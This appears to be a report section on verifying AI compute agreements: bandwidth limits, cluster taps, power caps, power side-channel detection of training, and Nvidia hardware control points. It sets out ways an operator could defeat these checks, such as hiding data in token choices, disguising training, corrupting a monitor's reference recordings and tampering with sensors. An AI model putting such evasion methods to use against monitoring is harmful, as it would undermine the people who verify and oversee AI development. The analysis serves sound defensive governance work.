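False alarms are a bigger problem. The formula assumes that every false record fails the check and every accurate one passes. If one accurate record in 1,000 failed, 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms, as many as the real detections from an operator who misreported 0.1 percent of its records. The facility must therefore reproduce correctly reported work with an error rate well below one in 1,000.

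### Imperfect replay and other leaks

Running a model twice on the same question doesn't always give the same answer. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences can change which token the model picks. If the verifier tolerates such differences, an operator can hide messages in the model's output by choosing between acceptable tokens.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 accelerators serving users at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. It could also carry one of the compressed Llama 3 updates from the earlier example in 27 minutes, so low-communication training makes this leak more useful to an operator with several sites. The estimate is a worst case, because a data center serving users at full capacity has no accelerators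 left for secret training.

Exact replay would close most of this gap. Some software already gives identical results when the hardware, programs and grouping of requests stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model. The operator would need to log all those conditions, and the verifier would need the same type of accelerator or a program that imitates it exactly.

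The device is also useless if data can leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else monitors the whole site for hidden cables, radios and signals sent through the power lines. That monitoring may be harder than building the device, since the operator controls the building. They also do not limit hidden messages coming into the data center.

Even the strictest limit on outgoing data cannot prevent forbidden work inside a site. An operator could train a dangerous model and use it there, sending out only a short answer, such as a decision or a chemical formula. To detect this, the verifier would need evidence of what the accelerators were doing, from taps inside the cluster or from other measurements, such as how much current the accelerators draw.

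### Taps between the accelerators

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes placing taps inside the cluster. Taps on individual accelerators' links would reveal the most, but those links carry about a terabyte per second, and some are proprietary or sealed in the same package as the chip. Taps between servers would handle about 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to retrofit. Like controls on network cards, they would miss NVLink traffic.

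Taps inside the cluster would handle much more data than a device at the edge of the site. If each of 12,500 eight-GPU servers sent 100 gigabytes per second, the taps would handle about 30,000 times as much as the Secure Gateway Device in Cankaya and colleagues' example. A tap that stored everything could fill a 1-terabyte drive in seconds, so it would keep only a random sample. The sample would include the small programs that accelerators run, and a secure facility would rerun some of them to check that they do what the operator says. Nobody has yet worked out how to get a reliable account of the whole job from these fragments.

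If network cards encrypt traffic to keep out unapproved accelerators, a tap records only encrypted data. The operator would then have to give the decryption keys to the facility that analyzes the samples, under conditions that prevent the verifier from copying the keys.

The study also suggests a simpler test, in which a tap would send a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory and then request the data back. If the cluster returned it correctly, its memory would have had little room for a hidden model at that moment. The test would interrupt normal work, and an operator who knew when it was coming could move a hidden model to ordinary storage.

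Both kinds of tap depend on a facility where the two sides can rerun work safely. Scher and Thiergart warn that building one could take years of joint effort, because both sides may distrust the chips inside it. Bandwidth limits need no such facility and could be ready sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It finds that five include limits on bandwidth or delay and four include verification by devices outside the chip.

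Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspected sites to remain manageable even if dangerous models come to need much less computing power, because inspectors can always shut a site down. They consider undeclared sites the weak point. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Low-communication training makes this worse because several hidden sites below that size could train one model together over ordinary internet links, with no tap or speed limit on any of them.

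## Power limits as a brake on computation

A power limit can slow even a job that fits inside one rack, where limits on network speed have little effect. Data centers already cap power routinely to avoid overloading their wiring, but governance proposals rarely use these caps for enforcement. Ansari's taxonomy, for example, lists power only as something to monitor, and none of its seven enforcement mechanisms is a power cap. One weakness of power caps is that an accelerator can lose half its power and keep well over half its speed.

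### Where a limit can sit

A server's administrator can set an accelerator's power limit in watts through its driver, the software that connects the operating system to the chip. A power manager on the chip then slows the clock whenever the chip would otherwise exceed the limit. According to Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, the manager adjusts the clock within microseconds. The command to set the limit takes longer. *GridPilot* (2026) reports a response time of about 97 milliseconds over a dedicated control path in tests on three older V100 accelerators. With control software written only in Python, the slowest 1 percent of responses took more than 250 milliseconds.

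The BMC can set the same limit out-of-band, which takes control of it away from the server's operating system. This route is slower, and Kim and colleagues cite a time budget of 40 seconds for it.

A limit can also cover a whole server or a group of servers. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes how Microsoft Azure applied such limits to CPU servers. The shared power supplies measured the total draw and alerted the servers when it approached the limit. Each server's baseboard management controller (BMC) then divided the server's allowance among its processors, which usually brought their combined draw below that allowance in less than two seconds.

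A group limit lets the operator decide which chips get the power. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) examines a server whose accelerators share 4,800 watts, with some chips getting more than others depending on their work. An operator could likewise protect a forbidden job from the limit by taking power from a permitted one.

Power equipment farther from the chip protects wiring and can't adjust the chip's clock. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site where the panels that feed the racks can each carry up to 197.5 kilowatts. Upstream are 60 main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each. When a panel or switchboard nears its limit, Meta's software lowers the power cap on every accelerator fed by that device.

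| Where the limit sits | Who normally controls it | What it affects | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | Server administrator | One accelerator | Tenths of a second |
| Out-of-band GPU limit | BMC administrator | One accelerator | Up to tens of seconds |
| Server BMC | BMC administrator | One server | About 2 seconds on Azure's CPU servers |
| Rack power shelf | Data center staff | One rack, by signaling its servers or cutting their power | Depends on the servers' response |
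| Distribution panel or breaker | Data center electricians | Several racks or a whole hall | Almost at once for a short circuit, minutes for a slight overload |

Governance seldom needs a fast response, because a large training run lasts for weeks. The number of devices a verifier must guard matters more than response speed. Meta's site has 83,000 GB200 accelerators and 60 main switchboards, so each switchboard feeds about 1,400 accelerators. Guarding the switchboards would be far easier than guarding every chip, but a power limit at a switchboard would also slow the permitted work in the same hall.

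Brief spikes in power draw complicate limits at the rack. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), energy storage in the rack can absorb them before they reach the building's supply. A meter upstream would then record a smoother load than the accelerators draw. This hardly weakens a limit on training, which can take weeks, because a battery that covers a spike can't power a rack for that long.

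### Why half the power can leave 79 percent of the speed

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch. The power this takes, called dynamic power, is roughly:

```
dynamic power ≈ C × V² × f
```

Here C is the capacitance of the switching circuits (how much charge they store per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. A faster clock needs a higher voltage. If the two rise in proportion, dynamic power rises with the cube of the frequency, and a chip with half its dynamic power can still run at:

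```
0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79 of its original frequency
```

When work keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, a chip's speed is proportional to its clock rate. Dynamic power scales roughly with the cube of the clock rate, so halving it leaves the chip with about 79 percent of its speed. To halve the speed, a verifier would have to cut dynamic power by seven-eighths.

This approximation ignores static power, which the chip uses whether or not its transistors switch. Kim and colleagues include it by writing total power as A + B × f^(1+α), where f is the clock frequency, A doesn't depend on the clock and α is greater than zero. Suppose a 700-watt accelerator uses 150 watts of static power and 550 watts of dynamic power, which falls as the clock slows. A 350-watt cap leaves 200 watts of dynamic power, so by the cube law the chip runs at 71 percent of full speed. A 200-watt cap leaves only 50 watts, and the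 chip runs at about 45 percent of full speed.

The cube law also stops applying when the voltage reaches the minimum the circuits need to function. After that, only the frequency can fall, so halving dynamic power halves the speed. Deep caps therefore slow computation much more than they would under the cube law.

The error is in the opposite direction for work that spends most of its time waiting for memory. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, found that the H100 kept its full memory bandwidth even under a 200-watt cap. The cap slowed the arithmetic circuits but not the memory clock, so a program that mainly moves data might hardly slow down.

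### Measured losses in training

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a computing center in Erlangen, Germany, tested Llama 3 8B, a much smaller relative of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, on four accelerators in one server. The table gives speed as a share of the same chip's speed at 700 watts.

| Chip and work | Speed at 400 W | Speed at 200 W |
|---|---|---|
| H100, training | 82% | 32% |
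| H200, training | 65% | 26% |
| H100, answering users | 84% | 36% |
| H200, answering users | 75% | 24% |

The cube law predicts 83 percent of full speed at 400 watts, which almost exactly matches the H100's training result. At 200 watts it predicts 66 percent, about twice the measured result for either chip. The H200 loses more speed because its faster memory uses more power, leaving less for arithmetic. Ujeniya and colleagues measured up to 220 watts for the H200's memory, compared with 120 for the H100's.

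For *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of tests, with 131 half-hour training runs on up to 32 H200s and power caps from 200 to 700 watts. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost and averaged the result over the caps. A score of 1 means speed falls by the same percentage as power, and a higher score means speed falls by less.

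Every job lost a smaller percentage of its speed than of its power, with ratios of power cut to speed loss from 1.10 to 2.67. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had a median ratio of 1.27, so a 10 percent power cut slows them by about 8 percent. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had ratios of 1.43 in training from scratch and 2.10 in fine-tuning, where a 10 percent cut reduces speed by less than 5 percent. A regulator that set the same cap for everyone would therefore slow some developers much more than others, and developers might choose model designs that lose less speed under a cap.

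Colangelo and colleagues work for Emerald AI, which sells software for reducing data centers' power use, so they have an interest in finding that caps do little harm. Their result is still consistent with the Erlangen tests at moderate caps. However, lowering the cap by 71 percent, to 200 watts, cut the Erlangen H200s' speed by 74 percent, so the loss of speed was no longer proportionally smaller than the reduction in the cap.

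### Caps that do nothing, and caps that bite suddenly

A cap has no effect on a chip that draws less than the limit. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran five models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200. The chip drew 147 to 292 watts when generating text in single conversations or in batches with short answers. Lowering the cap from 700 watts to 280 changed speed by less than 3 percent in these cases. When the chip generated long answers for many users at once, the same cap cut speed by up to 44 percent.

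Blackwell chips can show the same pattern with a sharper drop in speed. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, which are smaller than the accelerators in an NVL72. Each card used about 420 watts while the model solved math problems one at a time. A 400-watt cap did not slow the model, but a 300-watt cap made it run 3.1 times slower.

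The larger B300 can draw 1,100 watts. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) found that some image-recognition jobs used only 36 to 53 percent of that maximum, while another image model used 95 to 97 percent. A 600-watt cap would not affect the first group but would slow the other model.

Limiting a chip's clock speed directly could separate training from other work a little better than limiting its power. Ma and colleagues set the H200's clock to 390 megahertz, about a fifth of its maximum, and several of the small models they tested still generated text at nearly full speed. Training depends much more on arithmetic, so a similar limit would probably cut it to around a fifth of its normal speed. A verifier could therefore slow training while sparing small-scale service. But commercial services often handle many users at once, and a limit that low would slow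 many of these services too.

### The lowest cap and a frontier training run

Colangelo and colleagues treat 200 to 700 watts as the H200's full operating range, and they also lowered the H100 to 200 watts. The B200's range is 200 to 1,000 watts, so capping it at the minimum might slow it proportionally more than the H200. None of these studies measured training on a B200 at 200 watts.

Chips don't always stay within their lowest power caps. Ujeniya and colleagues found that an H200 under a 200-watt cap drew about 250 watts in a memory-heavy test, even though its arithmetic clock had fallen to the minimum of 345 megahertz. In the Erlangen tests, caps below 400 watts were unreliable on AMD's MI300X. Some honest operators would be accused of cheating under a rule that assumed every accelerator would stay under 200 watts.

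Even when the cap works, it only delays a frontier training run. A three-month run would take more than nine months on H100s, which the cap slows to 32 percent of normal speed, and almost a year on H200s. That delay might be useful in a crisis, or long enough to make a model obsolete before it was finished. But an operator could make up for the lost speed by using more chips. About 50,000 H100s at the minimum cap would match the 16,000 that Meta used for Llama 3.

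A verifier might be able to slow a whole training job by strictly capping the power of only a few servers, at least until the operator removed those servers from the job. The accelerators in a large training job usually run in step, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. For this reason, Ardestani and colleagues lower the caps on all accelerators under an overloaded device together.

### A 100-megawatt site with half its power

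A power limit on the whole site can be set below the sum of the individual chips' minimum limits, because the operator then has to turn some chips off. The operator can choose how many, and that choice greatly affects how much computation the site can still do.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s. Each draws 700 watts at full speed, and the CPUs, fans and network equipment that serve it use a constant 300 watts. The site draws 100 megawatts. Using the Erlangen training results, and assuming that the job divides perfectly among any number of chips, the operator could get the following amounts of computation, measured in full-speed H100s:

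| Site limit | All 100,000 chips on | Fewer chips at 400 W | Fewer chips at 700 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 82,000 | 82,000 | 70,000 |
| 50 MW | 32,000 | 58,600 | 50,000 |
| 20 MW | not possible | 23,500 | 20,000 |

At 50 megawatts, running every chip is the worst option, because the equipment around the chips uses 30 megawatts before they do any work. The operator does best by turning off about 29,000 chips and running the rest at 400 watts each. The site then keeps almost 59 percent of its speed with half its power.

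Meta did a similar calculation before building its site. Ardestani and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of power, running more GB200s at 960 watts would give about 11 percent more performance than running fewer at the 1,200-watt maximum. A site planned this way has already made the power cuts that reduce speed the least, so a later cut would slow it more than it would slow a site whose chips had been running at full power.

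A regulator would have to limit the 100,000-chip site to less than 14 megawatts to bring its computing power below that of Meta's Llama 3 cluster. The site could still answer many users' questions, but four-fifths of its accelerators would be off. A government might impose such a limit in an emergency, but it would be an expensive way to enforce a routine rule about training because it would restrict all of the site's work.

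### Trials with electricity companies

Electricity companies have tested whether an outside party can signal an AI cluster to use less power. They want large customers to reduce demand when the grid is short of electricity, a practice called demand response. In return, a data center might get its grid connection sooner.

In May 2025, Emerald AI ran a trial on 256 Nvidia A100s in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) report in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that the cluster cut its power by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand. The jobs were typical AI workloads chosen for the test. After consulting industry partners, the researchers marked each job with the slowdown it could tolerate, from none to 50 percent. To cut power, Emerald AI's software capped accelerators, paused jobs or gave jobs fewer chips. Across 33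 experiments, every job stayed within its tolerance.

In a London trial in December 2025, the utility National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) spent five days sending instructions through a web portal to a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra accelerators. Some instructions arrived without notice. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster cut its power use by 30 percent within 40 seconds and by 40 percent in about a minute. The cluster also held reductions of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours and met all of more than 200 power targets.

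These are good demonstrations of remote control, though on small clusters. S&P Global (2025) reported plans to build on such trials at Aurora, a larger facility in Virginia. Meta's site offers some evidence from a much larger cluster, because its software already adjusts power caps across thousands of accelerators, but Meta itself issues the instructions.

The trials also show that a site limit may have little effect on the job a regulator cares about. During the long London reductions, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their performance while less urgent jobs absorbed the cuts, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. A company rushing to finish a forbidden model would give that model the highest priority, so a 40 percent power cut might barely slow its training if the cluster had enough other work to pause.

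An operator with several sites could also get around a power limit by moving other work to a different site. In a separate test that Williams and colleagues describe, software moved 10 percent of users' requests from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois when the Virginia grid was under strain. Under a governance limit, the same shift would free power in Virginia for the forbidden job, so the verifier would need to limit both sites.

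### When the operator wants the power back

All these trials depended on the operator's cooperation. In Phoenix, the software set power caps with Nvidia's ordinary driver command on each server, and an administrator could raise them with the same command. A governance agent on the BMC could enforce a lower limit that the operating system can't override, but only if the operator doesn't tamper with the BMC or its firmware.

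The operator could also get around the cap by tampering with the circuit that an accelerator uses to measure its own current. If the circuit read too low, the accelerator would run faster than the cap should allow. Altering thousands of accelerators this way would take a lot of skilled work. A meter in the rack's power distribution unit might reveal the tampering, since such units can report each rack's power every second, as they do in the cluster that *Green500* (2026) describes. The verifier would have to check that nobody had replaced the meter or run a cable around it.

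A power limit set by smaller breakers, cables or transformers would be harder to defeat than any software setting. If a rack needs 120 kilowatts and its supply can carry only 60, the operator cannot get the rest without installing new equipment. That takes longer than changing a setting and leaves evidence for an inspector. The delay also makes the limit awkward for a regulator that wants to relax it for permitted work.

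The electricity company's ability to cut supply is the only power control that a data centre's operator doesn't own. In Great Britain, some customers get connected to the grid sooner by agreeing that the electricity network may cut some or all of their demand during faults or periods of heavy load, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. These contracts are for managing the grid, so a government would need separate legal authority to use them to limit a training run. But the equipment and procedures for reducing a site's supply from outside would already exist.

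An operator can respond to a power limit by generating its own electricity. Many data centers have backup generators, and *AI Application Benchmarking* notes that some large AI companies have installed gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power. In the 100,000-chip example, about 14 megawatts of generation could run a cluster as powerful as the one that trained Llama 3, even if the electricity company cut the site off. A verifier relying on power limits would therefore have to monitor generators and fuel deliveries as well as the grid connection.

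## Measuring power from outside to check what a chip is running

A power limit slows permitted and forbidden jobs alike, but a detailed recording of a chip's power use can help a verifier tell them apart. Thousands of readings per second form a pattern that depends on what the chip is doing, while an hourly average reveals little about the software.

Training has a distinctive power pattern because it repeats three phases. The accelerator runs the model on some data, calculates how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. Inference, which means running the model to answer users' questions, involves only the first phase. The update depends mainly on memory speed and leaves the arithmetic circuits with little to do, so the current drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this drop distinguishes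 training more than any other feature.

### A probe around the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that a technician can clamp around a power cable. When the current changes, the magnetic field around the cable changes too, which produces a voltage in the loop. The coil works without the chip manufacturer's help, and the operator's software can affect its readings only by changing the work the chip does. It is therefore well suited to a retrofit, provided nobody tampers with it. It can't measure a steady current, so a verifier who also wants to know the total energy needs an ordinary meter.

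Accelerators already report their own power, temperature and memory use, and reading these values doesn't slow the chips down. However, *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that Nvidia's power readings refresh only about ten times a second. A more serious problem is that the operator's software collects the readings, so the operator could fake them or replay old ones from a permitted job while running a forbidden one.

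*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a verifier could rely on a chip's own readings only if the path from the sensor to the monitoring software were tamper-resistant. The chip's reports would also need the same signing and software checks as reports from a BMC. A verifier that uses its own probe does not need to secure the chip's reporting.

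### Programs that recognize training

Rahman and Tajdari tested the chip's own readings on nine types of GPU. They recorded nine values once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training.

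They then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and refitting the program to catch them. It usually caught disguises that were missing from its examples, but detection fell to 43 percent for the hardest one, which was designed to exploit the inner workings of an earlier version of the program. When training was spread over several accelerators, detection was at least 99.6 percent. That result matters more for governance because no frontier model is trained on a single chip.

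Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took about 10 million readings per second from one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program reached 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It still reached about 95 percent with 256 times fewer readings, so cheaper equipment may be good enough.

They also tested four disguises, each time leaving that disguise out of the program's examples. Detection was at least 99 percent for three of them but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which hid small updates among ordinary inference. Adding a second test, which looked for the drop in current during each update, raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the models measured. With a 69 percent cut, an operator would need more than three times as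 many chips to train at the same pace.

### Flagging anything the operator did not declare

A program of this kind depends on someone having anticipated roughly how an operator might cheat. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative, in which the verifier records the work the operator has declared and later flags anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The check worked as follows:

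1. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, such as how much of the signal fell in each frequency range.
2. A program called an isolation forest learned from the declared work alone. It gives a high score to any window that is easy to separate from those examples.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the alarm threshold, at the score that 5 percent of their windows exceeded.
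4. The monitor then scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five in a row exceeded the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had learned from no examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

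| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The chip's own sensors | Current probe | Current probe |
| Hardware | Nine GPU types | One H200 | One H200 |
| Examples needed | Training and other work | Training and other work | Declared work only |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Hardest unfamiliar disguise | 43% detected | 48–88%, or at least 98% with a second test | At least 99.9%, without the other studies' hardest disguise |

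Kimpson's result looks the strongest, but it comes from a narrower test. The model had only 168 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as Llama 3. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and the operator was not allowed to touch the probe.

The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised none while the chip was generating answers, though such a short test can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, inspectors of a cluster with 16,000 accelerators would face about 1,800 false alarms an hour. They could investigate only when many chips set off alarms together, since a large training run involves thousands. But a routine software update could also change the power pattern on thousands of chips at once.

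### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on the reference recordings, and Kimpson found that mistakes in them can cause two kinds of failure. A loud failure produces constant alarms during permitted work. For example, when Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice this immediately and could record the missing work.

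In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training but raises no alarms during permitted work. This happened when Kimpson left idle time out of the examples of normal work but included it in the recordings that set the threshold. The monitor then scored idle windows as highly unusual, which pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training, so it missed all 188 episodes.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training a model while the verifier records the reference. The recordings used to set the threshold contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training made the monitor miss every window of the best-hidden training run. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the recorded windows exceed, so once training made up 5 percent of them, the threshold rose to the scores that training produces.

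A verifier can test for silent failure by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle examples, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But the monitor corrupted by 90 seconds of training still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training, while missing the disguised run. So the test has to include training that closely resembles permitted work, which means the verifier must still anticipate disguises even though the program doesn't learn from them.

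The safest approach is for the verifier to supervise the reference recordings, a step Kimpson compares to authenticating the sample warhead that inspectors use to check others. The verifier should also record on several days, because checks against four minutes of recordings from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A commercial operator that often changes its models would probably need frequent new recordings, and each session would be another chance to corrupt them.

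The alternative also has problems with unfamiliar work. Kimpson fitted Gargiulo and Kulp's program to their published recordings, including the disguises, and it flagged all of the declared prompt-reading as training. When fitted without the disguises, it accepted most prompt-reading but completely missed one hidden training run. A version fitted to both training and the declared work on the same chip did almost as well as the new check, so much of the new check's advantage may come from having examples of the declared work. A verifier could use both methods.

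An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the chip is running undeclared work, which may or may not be training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 percent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Conversely, generating practice answers for a model being trained elsewhere would probably look like permitted inference, even though it contributes to training. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as their designs converge.

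### How much work the total energy could hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power meters to estimate a chip's total computation and comparing the estimate with the work the operator declares. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a comparison could miss.

The difficulty is that operations don't all use the same energy. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured costs from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even if the verifier confirms that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, its cost could be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden 8-bit operations can cost as little as 0.51. An operator could attribute too much energy to the declared work and spend the difference on hidden work, up to the smaller of two limits:

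```
energy limit:    h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26
capacity limit:  (1 − h) × 2
```

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for anything besides computing, and the 2 is there because the A100 computes twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. When h is 0.42, both limits are about 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

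This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity. They lowered the theoretical limit to 5.9 percent with several more checks and assumptions, but one of those checks is observing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet do reliably. Total energy is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the pattern of the current is more informative.

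### From one card to a rack or a site

Both probe studies measured an H200 plug-in card with its own power cable. In an NVL72 rack, a probe on a compute tray's supply would instead measure four accelerators together with their CPUs and network cards. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs. A verifier would need to find out whether one chip's forbidden work still shows up in the combined current.

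Combining the readings may help detect large training runs, because thousands of chips compute and then exchange data in step, making the whole site's power rise and fall roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a site meter and a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

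The meter would need to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent at one reading per second, the rate of some existing rack meters. The most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 percent more computation in a small experiment.

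These results are promising, but the power data all came from a simulation. The energy storage that absorbs brief power spikes could also flatten this rhythm without slowing the training. The verifier would then have to place a meter between the storage and the chips. Permitted fine-tuning produces a similar rhythm, so the alarm would be most useful at sites that had declared only inference.

Electricity records might also help find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a 10-megawatt load could belong to many kinds of industry, and that a verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation to see it. Parshall (2026) is more optimistic about finding much smaller sites in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Sixteen H100s with cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a constant load,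 so a site with its own meter would stand out.

A site behind a larger building's meter would not. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 H100s, and that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 of them to finish within two years. If inspectors visited 5,298 at random over that time, their chance of missing every one would be:

```
(1 − 5,298/235,000)^131 ≈ 5%
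```

That is about 2,650 inspections a year, compared with roughly 30,000 by the US workplace-safety agency. The estimate assumes that inspectors always recognize the equipment and that the sites don't generate their own electricity.

### From an alarm to a response

The simplest use of power readings is to confirm that a chip has stopped running. A current probe can't stop the chip itself, so something else has to. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a data center's power draw after an emergency shutdown, while accounting for its backup generators.

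If the chips are still running, an alarm is a reason to investigate. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, because the operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to change its work. A regulator could refuse to renew the server's license until the operator explained. With weekly licenses, though, the server could keep running for up to 10.5 days even if a probe detected the training in three seconds. An automatic power cut would be much faster, but at the false-alarm rate Kimpson measured, it would interrupt a compliant cluster of 16,000 accelerators about once every two seconds.

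## Nvidia's baseboards and rack systems as control points

Nvidia sells both its accelerators and much of the equipment around them, so it could add a control to servers of many brands at once. It also signs the firmware for some of that equipment, which makes the firmware hard for an operator to replace. But the verifier and the operator would both have to trust Nvidia, and some of Nvidia's customers and their governments don't.

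### The board inside other companies' servers

Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others build eight-GPU servers around a finished Nvidia board called HGX. The H100 version holds the accelerators, the NVLink switch chips and Nvidia's own management controller, the HMC. The server maker adds the motherboard, host CPUs, power supplies, fans and an ordinary BMC.

The HMC collects temperatures, power readings and firmware versions from the parts on the board and passes them to the server's BMC through Redfish. The BMC sends power limits and firmware updates to the HMC. The table shows who usually controls each part of such a server.

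| Part | Usual source of the firmware | What a server maker or cloud company can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and NVLink switch chips | Nvidia | Nothing, without Nvidia's signature |
| HMC | Nvidia | Nothing, without Nvidia's signature |
| Server BMC | Server maker, or an operator using OpenBMC | The firmware, and on some servers the whole control board |
| Host CPU's startup firmware | Server maker | The firmware |
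| Network cards | Nvidia, or a cloud company such as AWS | The card, unless it is built into Nvidia's board |
| Power supplies and fans | Server maker | The parts and their firmware |

For a governance agent, the HMC has one clear advantage over the server's BMC. Cloudflare can write its own BMC firmware but couldn't load its own onto the HMC. Nvidia could therefore add a license check to the HMC without relying on each server maker to protect the check.

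The HMC still depends on the BMC to communicate with the outside world, so it would need the same kind of expiring license. Lowering the power limit through the HMC would be as weak a penalty as lowering it through the BMC.

Nvidia designs a growing share of the server. The eight network cards that carry training traffic are built into the HGX B300 board, so an operator or verifier can no longer simply replace one with another company's governance card. In the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia also designed the host CPUs and the NVLink switch trays.

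### What Vera Rubin changed

Nvidia still sells an eight-GPU board in the Vera Rubin generation, so its board remains separate from the rest of the server. The bigger changes are in the rack. Before the launch, JPMorgan analysts expected Nvidia to start supplying complete compute trays, which would leave server makers with less to design. AWS uses its own Nitro cards in these racks, which suggests that large customers can still negotiate exceptions.

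Nvidia also removed the internal cables from the compute tray and says assembly takes about five minutes instead of two hours. This design would make it easier for technicians to install a governance part and for an operator to remove it.

The rack has 36 NVLink switch chips, up from 18 in the GB200 version, and can keep running while a technician removes a switch tray. A verifier therefore couldn't assume that opening a tray would interrupt the operator's work. These changes, together with rack-wide attestation and the Astra links between BlueField and ConnectX, give Nvidia more places to enforce a rule. None of them is a governance control yet, because the operator still decides which machines may work together.

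### How NVLink switches admit an accelerator

The switches can't carry useful traffic until software tells them where to send it. Nvidia calls this software Fabric Manager. In an HGX H100 server it runs on the host CPU, and in an NVL72 it runs on one of the switch trays. In the eight-GPU server, it works roughly as follows:

1. The accelerators and switches start and establish their NVLink connections.
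2. Fabric Manager finds out which chips are present and compares their connections with the expected layout.
3. It writes routing tables into the switches, which determine where each accelerator's data can go.
4. The accelerators' driver learns that the network is ready and lets programs start.

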